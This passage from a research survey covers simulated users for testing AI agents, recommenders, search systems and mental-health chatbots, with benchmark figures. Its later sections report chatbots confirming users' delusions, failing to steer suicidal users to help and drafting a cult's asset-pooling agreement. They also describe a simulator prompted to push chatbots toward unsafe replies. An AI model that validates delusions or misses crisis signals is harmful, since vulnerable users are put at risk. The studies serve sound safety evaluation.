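The fifth component is *outcome calibration*. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap at each level between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks. An average gap of 0.12 gives a score of 88. The sixth component uses the same method to measure how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The index is the unweighted average of all six components.

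| Component | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 31.5 | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | 84.4 | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.6 | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 72.4 | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcome calibration | 90.4 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Agreement of ratings | 73.7 | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 71.2 | 76.0 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 models. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. The small Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5, higher than Claude Opus 4 at 59.2.

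Equal weights make the index a poor guide for a developer who mainly needs accurate success rates. An average error of 12 points in the success rate lowers the index by only 2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an error of 8 points, as small as the one between different groups of people, but its index was 60.3 because its behavior and ratings differed so much from people's. The component for reactions to errors counts words and phrases in all of the customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, so it is less exact than its name suggests.

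### Success rates, ratings and rewards

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general language models that played the customer, and the highest rate was 77.8%. One task, returning an air purifier, shows how a simulated customer can make the agent's work easier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and asked for a refund through PayPal. The person needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three.

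Language models also rated the same conversations higher than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall performance. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

The people who had played the customers often disagreed with the automatic reward. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1. They therefore judged the outcome about equally favorably in both groups, and their ratings of efficiency and other qualities hardly differed.

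When the reward and the customers' ratings disagree, the reward may still be right. Customers can't see the database, so they may be satisfied with an agent that has returned the wrong item. They may also misread their own instructions, ask for the wrong thing and be satisfied when they get it. But τ-bench has known errors in its tasks and scoring, and a correct booking can follow a tiresome conversation. Developers therefore need ratings of the experience as well as a reward based on the records.

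Correcting known faults can create new ones, as happened with the more realistic prompt that lowered GPT-5-mini's index. The prompt included an instruction to express uncertainty, and the share of messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The score for reactions to errors fell from 73.6 to 50.1. This was only one prompt on one model, so it doesn't show that prompting can't help.

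The human results have limits too. The participants were playing a role, and someone who skims a paragraph of instructions may forget a request that a real customer would remember, which would make the human success rate too low. The researchers also used a judge model to discard conversations in which participants hadn't made a reasonable effort to follow their instructions. Some real customers are careless too, so discarding these conversations would make the success rate too high. People talked only to the GPT-5.2 agent. When the researchers repeated the test of five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the order of the simulators stayed nearly the same, but this doesn't show how people would have behaved with that agent.

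### Customers from different groups

A single human success rate can also hide large differences between people. *Lost in Simulation* compared groups of customers on 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. It used three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from zero to five successes in five runs with simulated customers, so the agent's success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design.

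Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2% and did not differ significantly from each other.

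The average calibration error was 11.7 points for the white group and 20.3 for the Black group. Some of this difference arises because the agent's success rate was 11 points lower for the Black group, and one simulated success rate can't match both. The study doesn't identify what caused the gap, and it can't be attributed to dialect alone because the groups differed in both race and dialect. The two groups wrote messages of almost the same length and were about equally polite, but the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks for the Black participants, compared with 25.2% for the white participants.

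Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home in Mumbai reduced the simulator's calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyan participants raised their error by 8.6 points.

The simulator seemed to underestimate the agent most on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded in simulation but succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. This gap is probably exaggerated, because a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of five failures in a row. Some of the tasks labeled 0% therefore likely had a higher true success rate.

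Conversations with human customers also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with humans and 40.0% of those with simulators. In *CUEing User Simulators*, people caused only 21% of the failures in their conversations. The two studies used different tasks and agents, and they may also have used different standards for blame. For example, if a customer gives the wrong order number and the agent doesn't notice, a reader could reasonably blame either.

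### A human result from another agent

Phan and colleagues tested a GPT-5.5 agent with MIMESIS and other simulators. They report that it succeeded with 63.6% of human customers. Its success rate was more than 82% when leading language models played the customers and about 48% when two small Qwen models did.

However, Phan and colleagues almost certainly reused the 63.6% human result from the earlier *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, where the agent was GPT-5.2, so the figure belongs to a different agent. That paper reports the same 63.6%, and the two papers' human-to-human scores also match, apart from rounding, on all four behavioral components and on calibration. Phan and colleagues also say they lacked the human ratings needed for the sixth component, which would be odd if they had run the human study themselves.

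The gap of about 20 points between people and the leading models therefore reflects a change of agent as well as a change of customer. If GPT-5.5 would succeed with 73% of people, the leading models' rates would be about 10 points too high, and a trained simulator that gave exactly 63.6% would be about 9 points too low. The claim that trained simulators better predict human success rates depends on GPT-5.5's success rate with people, which nobody seems to have measured. The comparison between simulated customers avoids this problem because it used the same agent, and it shows that the choice of simulated customer can change the success rate by more than 35 points.

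### Reporting a test

Suppose an airline's assistant succeeds in 320 of 400 conversations with a simulated customer. That 80% success rate means little unless the developer also reports which model and version played the customer, its prompt, temperature and stopping rule, and the number of runs per task.

The developer should then repeat the test with a simulated customer built on a different model, preferably one trained on real users' messages, and report both results separately. In *Lost in Simulation*, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. If one agent beats another by 5 points with only one of the two customers, it isn't clearly better. Results with adversarial customers belong in a separate table.

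The developer next audits the failures. If critical customer errors caused 32 of the 80 failures, removing them raises the success rate to 320/368, or 87%. This correction overstates the success rate if some successful conversations also had critical errors, because those stay in the count. It is fairer to check all the conversations and exclude every one with a critical error. The developer should publish the rate before and after the correction.

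Finally, the report should include a small human study with the same version of the assistant. If the assistant succeeds in 80% of simulated conversations and 66% of human ones on the same tasks, the estimate for real customers is 66%, with a margin of error that depends on the number of human conversations.

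## Simulated users for recommender and search systems

People on a video or shopping site mostly click, watch, buy or leave, and rarely write anything, so a recommender system has to infer their tastes from these actions. A simulated user for such a site therefore needs to model accurately how people choose, more than how they write.

The logs are also harder to interpret. People can only click on what the old recommender showed them, so a lack of overlap between the old and new policies is a constant problem. Even a click is ambiguous because, as Gao and colleagues note, people sometimes choose things they turn out not to like.

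Tastes can also shift over weeks, partly in response to the recommendations. Mladenov and Hsu (2019) point out in *RecSim* that static datasets such as the MovieLens movie ratings are a poor basis for predicting how a very different recommender would perform in the long run, because they omit many factors that influence people's choices.

### A simple model of choice

A common model gives each item on the page a *utility*, a number for how much the user wants it, and also gives leaving a utility. With *n* items, the user picks item *i* with probability

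P(i) = exp(u_i) / [exp(u₀) + exp(u₁) + … + exp(u_n)]

where u₀ is the utility of leaving. This formula is called a softmax, or a multinomial logit.

Suppose a simulated viewer's utilities are 1.2 for cooking videos, 0.5 for news, 0 for football and 0 for leaving. Watching a video lowers the utility of its topic by 0.4 for the rest of the session, and each page raises the utility of leaving by 0.5. Every page offers one video on each topic.

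| Page | Cooking | News | Football | Leave | The viewer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 24% | 14% | 14% | Watches the cooking video |
| 2 | 34% | 25% | 15% | 25% | Watches the cooking video |
| 3 | 22% | 24% | 15% | 40% | Leaves |

The simulator draws each choice at random, so another session with the same viewer could end on page 1. To model changes over weeks, the developer could have each cooking video raise the viewer's lasting interest in cooking by 0.02. After 50 such videos, the utility would be one point higher, and the recommender's own suggestions would have caused part of the interest it was measuring.

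A recommender can exploit this model because the formula counts each video as a separate attraction, even when the videos are nearly identical. If page 2 contained three near-identical cooking videos, the chance of leaving would still fall from 25% to 20%. A recommender trained on this simulated viewer could learn to fill pages with near-copies, which would probably bore real people.

### From configurable users to learned ones

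RecSim, which Google released in 2019, lets developers build such simulations from parts. They specify what kinds of users and items exist, which of their features the recommender can observe, how users choose from a list, and how users' interests and satisfaction change afterwards. Mladenov and Hsu write that realism in every aspect of behavior was not an explicit goal. They used RecSim to test, for example, whether a method for recommending whole lists still worked under different assumptions about users. Such an experiment shows what would happen if the assumptions were true, but doesn't test them against real behavior. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) introduces a successor and gives the gap between simulation and real applications as a reason for it.

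*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) trained its simulated customers on about 400 million records of searches on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. One neural network generates customers and their search requests. A standard network of this kind produced mainly the most common types of customer, so the training rewarded variety and penalized departures from the real mix. Another network determines whether a customer buys something, turns the page or leaves. It was trained to make decisions that a detector could not tell from real ones.

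The recommender in training then exploited the simulator, which was most accurate for policies that resembled the logged one. Shi and colleagues wanted to keep new policies close to the old one, but in practice the old policy is often unavailable. They used the size of each action as a substitute. An action here is a list of numbers, *a*, that determines how the search engine ranks products, and most logged actions had a small length ‖a‖. The *action norm constraint* reduces the reward *r* for longer ones:

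r′ = r / (1 + ρ max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

With their settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, a purchase after an action of length 0.51 earns a reward of 0.67 instead of 1. Length is a rough substitute for difference from the logged actions, since a short action can still be unlike any of them. But on the real site, the policy trained with the constraint consistently led to more sales than the one trained without it.

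In live tests with real customers, 10.1% of result pages led to a purchase with the policy trained in Virtual Taobao, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies fitted directly to the logs. However, those two policies were simple regressions. The logs were also unusually suitable, because Shi and colleagues had collected them with a search engine that chose its actions at random and so tried many different ones.

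*Virtual-Taobao* also shows that a policy can perform worse as its simulator's data ages. Shi and colleagues trained policies in simulators fitted to one day of data and tested them in simulators fitted to later data. The policy trained with customers learned by simple imitation did worse than random choice after a month, while performance declined more slowly with the detector method. Neither kind of simulated customer could change its tastes over time. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that the system's actions in Virtual Taobao have no effect on what the user does in the next round.

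### Language models as viewers and shoppers

Simulated users built on language models can react to titles, descriptions and pictures instead of a list of numbers. Agent4Rec, an early example, simulates people who go through movie recommendations page by page. Each simulated person has a memory of earlier interactions and a profile drawn from a real user's ratings. The profile includes how many items the person rates, how closely those ratings follow the average, and how many genres they cover.

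*SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) adds a persona to this design. A language model reads a sample of one person's ratings and proposes five combinations of age, occupation and personality. It then scores how well each persona fits that person's ratings compared with other people's, and the simulator keeps the highest-scoring one. Because language models tend to rate everything highly, the prompt also says how picky the user is. It describes someone whose real ratings average below 3.5 out of 5 as "extremely picky".

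A SimUSER user sees four items per page, chooses which to watch, rates them, and decides whether to continue based on how satisfied and tired it is. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) model fatigue explicitly in their simulator, A/B Agent. Each session starts with a fixed budget of points, and each action uses fewer points the more the page interests the user. If viewing a dull page uses 3 points and viewing a fascinating one uses 1, a user with 12 points leaves after 4 dull pages or 12 fascinating ones.

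Zhang and colleagues also show that simulated click rates depend heavily on the underlying language model. They tested five recommendation methods on movies, from random choice to a neural network called DeepFM. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked all five in the same order, but their click rates for random recommendations were 23%, 9% and 29%. The estimated gain from replacing a list of popular movies with DeepFM also varied, from 9 to 14 percentage points. A company could use any of the three models to choose among these five methods, but not to forecast the chosen method's click rate.

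Tests on public data may overstate how well these simulators model people's tastes. When half of the movies in a set came from a real person's history, SimUSER identified which ones with 79% accuracy, compared with 69% for Agent4Rec. The movies and ratings came from the public MovieLens dataset, and *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) warns that language models can memorize recommendation data. Some of the simulators' accuracy may therefore come from memorized data rather than an understanding of people's tastes.

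### When the simulated user gives away the answer

A *conversational recommender* asks about the user's preferences before suggesting something. Researchers often test one by choosing a target item that a real person liked, telling a simulated user about it, and counting how often the recommender finds it. *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024), for instance, simulates people looking for a highly rated restaurant or book, using favorable reviews and facts such as cuisine and price.

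A simulated user that knows the target movie can leak it. When the recommender asks what kind of movie it wants, the simulated user may name the movie or describe the plot so exactly that only one title fits. Suppose a recommender would find the target in 40% of conversations without leaks, and the user leaks it in 30% of conversations. If the recommender always succeeds after a leak, its measured success rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%. A better recommender with a true rate of 60% would score 72%, so leaks also reduce the gap between the two from 20 points to 14.

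*Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* includes an explicit rule against revealing the answer. A developer can also remove titles from the simulated user's messages, but this leaves in recognizable plot summaries. To check for leaks, a developer can have a separate model guess the target from the opening message alone, for both simulated and real users. If the model succeeds far more often with simulated users, they are revealing too much.

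*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a related leak, in which the simulated user repeats titles from its viewing history word for word. It also reports that simulated users accept most suggestions, while real users reject nearly half.

Simulated users can also make the opposite error and reject relevant recommendations. In one example from *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024), a person was open to both movies and shows, but the simulated user rejected a relevant recommendation because it was a show. In another, it rejected a whole list of relevant movies because the person had already seen one of them.

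A fixed target encourages such rejections because any other item counts as a failure, even if the person would have enjoyed it. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes don't know what they want until they see the options. Giving the simulator a set of tastes and letting it judge each suggestion is more realistic for such users, and it also means the simulator has no target to reveal.

### Comparisons with live tests

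Companies with recommender systems regularly run *A/B tests*, in which they randomly assign users to an old or a new version of the system and compare the results. They can also check a simulator's predictions against what users did in these tests.

In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) simulated new users of YouTube Music, who choose artists they like before they start listening. Each person does this only once, so a bad experimental version permanently spoils their first impression. For each artist shown, the simulated user decides whether to select it and whether to continue. To learn how these decisions relate to taste, Hsu and colleagues studied people who had already been through the process and treated the artists they played most in the following weeks as their true favorites. These favorites partly reflect what the service recommended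 in those weeks, but Hsu and colleagues expect this influence to weaken over a longer period.

To guard against the usual failures, they trained the simulator on data from several versions of the selection process, so that it would cope better with a new one, and connected it to the real production system, so that tests included everything else that affects what a user sees. They report that the simulator reliably predicted how new versions performed on key measures after launch, which allowed them to run fewer live experiments. The task involved only two yes-or-no decisions per artist, which probably made it easier to predict than a whole shopping session.

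Bougie and Watanabe used SimUSER to estimate the average number of pages people visited in 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. Its estimates had a higher rank correlation with the live results than those of Agent4Rec and another simulator, RecAgent. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, then improved on these results with ContextSim, which gives each simulated user a daily schedule with places, moods, goals and budgets, so the same person may want different things at lunch and late at night. Each user's history stopped before the test began, so the simulator could not use later behavior.

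A simulator's predictions can correlate highly with real results across many tests even if it picks the wrong winner within each one. For example, people might visit an average of 2.0 pages with one version and 2.1 with the other in one test, and 5.0 and 5.1 in a second test. A simulator that swaps the numbers within each pair chooses the worse version both times, but its correlation is still high because it correctly predicts more page visits in the second test. The share of tests in which the simulator favored the real winner would be more useful to a company choosing between versions.

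More direct evidence comes from settings that the simulators selected and the platform then used. Real users' satisfaction was 3.82 with the original settings, 3.86 with settings chosen by nDCG (a standard score for how near the top a ranking places relevant items), 4.09 with SimUSER's choice and 4.24 with ContextSim's. However, the results for the first three settings are identical on every measure in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so the platform may have tried ContextSim's settings at a different time. In that case, a change in season or customers could explain part of their lead over SimUSER's.

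In *USERARENA*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of a predicted effect as well as its direction. They rebuilt the pages of a large Asian shopping platform and collected 64,729 real sessions from 11,010 users. They tested two ranking policies from a past A/B test on 5,000 simulated shoppers each, then divided the simulated change in click rate by the change in the live test, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect prediction.

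| Simulator | Simulated effect ÷ live effect | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 0.713 | 32% |
| STA | 0.297 | 29% |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 | 31% |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 | 19% |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, without extra training | 0.004 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.576 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.154 | – |

Among the general models, the small Qwen model hardly reacted to the change in ranking, while the two GPT-6 models reacted far more than people did. Customer-R1 predicted individual actions almost as well as OPTD but reproduced less than a fifth of the live effect. A model that predicts what shoppers do on a recorded page may therefore still fail to predict how they respond when the page changes.

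Zhao and colleagues trained their own simulator, OPTD, with a teacher model that receives a summary of what a shopper seemed to want over a whole session. The summary leaves out products and outcomes. The simulator doesn't receive the summary, but learns to assign its own replies roughly the same probabilities as the teacher would. Limiting how far the summary can shift those probabilities reduces the risk of look-ahead error.

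The ratio of 0.713 is weakly supported because it comes from only one pair of policies. Zhao and colleagues publish neither the size of the live effect nor margins of error. If about 5% of displayed products get a click, the live effect is 0.2 percentage points, and each simulated shopper sees 50 products, chance alone would give the ratio a standard error of about 0.3. The result would then be compatible with a simulator that predicts the effect perfectly or one that predicts less than half of it.

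More policy pairs are also needed to tell whether the error is stable. If OPTD always predicted about 70% of the live effect, a company could multiply its predictions by 1.4, but no single multiplier would work if it predicted 70% for a new ranking and 150% for new product photos. Every simulator in the table got the direction right, but a guess would be right half the time. Ten correct directions out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since guessing would achieve that only once in 1,024 attempts.

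### Search

Academic researchers seldom have access to live tests of search engines, so they compare simulators with official rankings instead. In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) used three years of iKAT, a public test of conversational search for which the US standards agency NIST had people label relevant passages. They assembled 12 search systems and ranked them twice, once by these labels and once by how their simulated user, AutoSim, rated its satisfaction with each system's top five passages.

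They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*, the number of pairs of systems in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It was 0.66 for 2023 and 0.91 for both 2024 and 2025. With 12 systems there are 66 pairs, so about 11 pairs were reversed in 2023 and about 3 in each later year.

Agreement was less reliable among systems of similar quality. For the six closest systems, τ was 0.87 in 2024 but only 0.33 in 2023. The 2023 value is equivalent to 5 reversed pairs out of 15 and is statistically indistinguishable from chance. When Zerhoudi and colleagues added two systems from the official 2023 test, AutoSim ranked one of them tenth out of 14, although it was third by the NIST labels. Developers usually have to choose between two good search engines, and they can't rely on AutoSim to pick the better one.

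The rankings also provide little evidence of how well AutoSim simulates a user. In repeated scoring of the 2023 systems, τ averaged 0.72 with a persona and 0.79 without one. The agreement therefore comes from the language model's ability to recognize relevant passages, which is what a judge model does.

The simulated user's behavior matters when it writes the search queries. With an ordinary prompt, its queries averaged 28 words and contained far more information than people's. In the 2024 conversations, people's queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. The simulated user's queries found something relevant on 57% of those same turns. People's queries had an average nDCG of 0.016, and the simulated user's average was 0.136 too high. Prompting for short queries reduced this error to 0.087, and fine-tuning on real messages reduced it to 0.014, which was not significantly different from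 zero.

A developer who required an nDCG of 0.05 before launch would have approved this system after testing it with the prompted user, but rejected it after testing it with real queries. The error was not significant on a smaller set of conversations from 2023, in which people's queries worked better. The iKAT organizers wrote the "real" queries, which may differ from those of ordinary searchers. The test also used keyword search, which works better when queries include every relevant detail. A search engine that fills in missing details from earlier turns would probably show a smaller difference.

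## Simulating vulnerable users to test and train for safety

Developers can't ethically test how a chatbot responds to someone planning suicide by asking people in crisis to talk to it, because it might encourage suicide. This rules out the kind of small trial that an airline can run after its simulated tests, where people can recover from a wrong booking. Yet about 1.2 million people a week already indicate a suicide plan or intent while using ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI report cited in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026).

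Some harms also build up over many turns, so a test of single replies would miss them. In one simulated conversation from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a user who admired the chatbot's wisdom began planning a cult disguised as a commune. A request for a membership agreement looks harmless on its own, but here the chatbot ended up drafting one that would have the cult's members pool their assets.

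The ethical objection applies to minors too. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot character. But simulating minors brings its own problems. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first version of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, left young people out because judging safety for them involves many special considerations, so its results don't apply to teenagers.

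A fixed script is an alternative to a simulated user. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 chatbots, one a day. The messages came from an invented man whose odd experiences gradually turned into psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Four trained psychology students rated the replies. Four chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated the messages as signs of illness. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated them as signs of illness from day 21, but never advised the man to step away from the chatbot. The fixed script allows an exact comparison between chatbots, but it can't adapt to their replies as a simulated user can.

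### From clinical profile to expert review

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, present a test called SIM-VAIL. It has five steps:

1. Psychiatrists write a clinical profile for each simulated user. SIM-VAIL covers five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment.
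2. Each user gets an intent. The user may want the chatbot to confirm a belief, give reassurance, become a close companion, play down symptoms, approve a risky plan, or glorify an extreme state of mind. Five vulnerabilities and six intents make 30 profiles.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the user for up to 10 turns. Its instructions are to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards an unsafe reply, but never to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. It can end the conversation early once it judges that the chatbot has failed.
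4. Judge models score every turn and the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental-health risk, such as encouraging dependence or going along with a delusion (a false belief that the person holds despite the evidence).
5. Clinicians rate a sample of the exchanges without seeing the judge's scores.

Each profile had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, or 810 conversations in all. The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Users with OCD drew few worrying replies unless their intent was to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. Simulated healthy adults with the same six intents drew lower risk scores, so the intents alone don't explain the results.

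Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behavior, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Since Claude models also played the users and judged the replies, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.90. They conclude that using related models doesn't explain its lead. But they compared the 1.90 with the other chatbots' scores from the original test, so retesting all the chatbots with GPT-5 in both roles might still produce a different order.

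### How risk changed during a conversation

Average risk rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues found four typical patterns: conversations stayed safe, gradually became less safe, became unsafe almost at once and stayed unsafe, or became unsafe for a while and then recovered.

The rise may have occurred because the chatbot's earlier replies made its later ones worse, or simply because the simulated user, which was trying to provoke a failure, pushed harder. To separate these explanations, the researchers took the first reply that scored 7 or more in each of about 500 conversations and had a model rewrite it to be safer. They then continued both the original and the rewritten conversations. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.41 points lower on average after the rewrite, with no clear sign that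 the effect was fading. One bad reply therefore does make later ones worse, although the effect is small on a 10-point scale.

Toning down the user's message just before the bad reply also made the reply safer. How well such a test applies to real people therefore depends on whether they would write what the simulated user wrote.

The expert review partly supports the scores. Twenty-seven doctors gave 488 ratings of single exchanges, and these correlated at 0.49 with the judge's ratings. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors are not a very reliable standard. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study also rated a third of the full conversations and agreed well with the judge, but had helped design the test.

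### Distress with and without a delusion

SIM-VAIL compares users who differ in many ways at once. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a delusion by simulating two versions of a conversation with the same person. The person was equally distressed in both versions but held a delusional belief in only one.

They built 30 personas from features of 40 publicly reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Each persona either believed that an AI was conscious or godlike, depended emotionally on an AI, or had received a spiritual revelation. Conversations lasted 16 turns and moved from casual talk through mild and moderate distress to thoughts of harming oneself or others. Both versions began with the same casual turns.

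Of the six chatbots, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The delusion also made two of the small models much less likely to suggest help in the final phase, when it mattered most. In that phase, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to some form of support at least once in 66% of distress-only conversations but only 22% of those with a delusion. For Qwen3-30B, the rates were 37% and 11%.

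The models generally recognized the distress but failed to act on it. When Aquilina and colleagues had the models assess distress before replying, they recognized at least moderate distress in 88% to 99% of the final turns with a delusion, and in 94% to 100% of those without one. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that every delusional claim a chatbot accepts makes it harder for the chatbot to object later. In conversations with a delusion, longer runs of accepted claims went with fewer offers of help (a correlation of −0.44), while in distress-only conversations they went with more (+0.26). This pattern fits their explanation, but confirming it would take an experiment like the rewriting in SIM-VAIL.

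They tried seven ways of making the four open models safer:

- Assessing the user's distress before replying cut the odds of a worse harm score to 0.36 times their usual level in distress-only conversations. With a delusion, this factor has to be multiplied by 2.69, which gives 0.97, or practically no improvement.
- A permanent safety instruction led the models to suggest help more often, but didn't significantly reduce how often they confirmed delusions.
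- Summarizing the conversation before replying made the models less likely to suggest help, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion.
- Judging whether the user was delusional and then writing guidance for the reply was the only method that significantly reduced agreement with delusions.

The last method depends on detecting the delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns that had no delusions. The conversations also diverged because the simulated user reacted to each reply, so a method may look better in the comparison partly because it led to an easier conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) similarly reports that adjusting replies to a running score of the user's delusion-related language substantially slowed the growth of that language.

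### Simulating how symptoms affect each other

Profiles like these list a person's symptoms, but not how one symptom leads to another. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) adds these links to its simulator with a *psychological network*, a diagram in which arrows connect events, thoughts, emotions, behaviors and physical sensations. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about personal problems, and the resulting isolation may make the anxiety worse.

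One model, the Observer, draws the network from a patient profile, and another, the Actor, plays the patient. Some links start out hidden, as if the patient weren't yet aware of them, and the conversation can reveal them. To train the Actor, Li and colleagues had it hold several conversations with a simulated therapist. The Observer then redrew the network from each conversation alone, and they trained the Actor to favor the conversations whose redrawn network was closest to the original. This rewards the Actor for behaving as the network predicts, but doesn't test whether the network describes real patients accurately.

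Li and colleagues compared the system with plain prompting by adding one part at a time. GPT-5 rated authenticity and realism from 1 to 5, and fit with the profile from 0 to 1.

| Simulated patient | Authenticity | Realism | Fit with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with a profile | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.96 |
| Untrained model with a network by GPT-5 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.95 |
| Untrained model with a network by the Observer | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.95 |
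| Trained Actor with a network by the Observer | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.94 |

The network and the training each raised the ratings by about the same amount. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees also interviewed SimAI and three earlier patient simulators for 15 minutes each. They gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, but rated its consistency at 3.87, below the best earlier simulator's 4.47. They didn't interview the plainly prompted model, so the evidence that SimAI is better than plain prompting comes from GPT-5's ratings.

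Psychologists can also play the vulnerable user. Nicholls and colleagues ran an experiment this way, and Li and colleagues applied its scoring scheme to conversations with 42 SimAI users. GPT-4o had the highest risk, Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, and Gemini 3 Pro was in between. The failures resembled those the psychologists had found, such as excessive agreement with harmful reasoning. A psychologist can notice an odd reply and follow it up, but can't repeat the conversation hundreds of times. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether conversations with simulated users and with psychologists would produce the same ranking of chatbots. A developer would need that comparison before replacing psychologists with simulated users.

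Their test also used prefilled conversation text, a technique they took from Anthropic's *system card* for Claude Opus 4.5. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Prefilling lets researchers test a chatbot deep into a long conversation, but the chatbot didn't write all of the text it has to continue from.

### VERA-MH and its clinicians

VERA-MH, developed at the mental-health company Spring Health, focuses on suicide risk. The current version, described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), has 100 personas: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Each persona has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot.

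A judge model then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with those about the most serious failures. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and made clear the limits of an AI. The developer can then see which mistake lowered the chatbot's rating. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one company's chatbot at around $220.

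Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version, with 10 personas, against the ratings of six clinicians employed by Spring Health. Three of the clinicians rated each of 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Their agreement with each other was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the main judge's agreement with the majority view was 0.81. The clinicians agreed with each other much more than the doctors in SIM-VAIL did, probably because VERA-MH's questions are narrow and its clinicians had trained on the scoring guide. High agreement shows that people can apply the guide consistently, but it doesn't show that following the guide protects patients.

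The clinicians' most common disagreement was also the most serious kind, with one choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". The four judge models tested missed between 15% and 23% of the majority's ratings of high potential for harm. Even so, the test uncovered a widespread failure. In half of the conversations, according to the main judge, the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger.

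### Training with simulated vulnerable users

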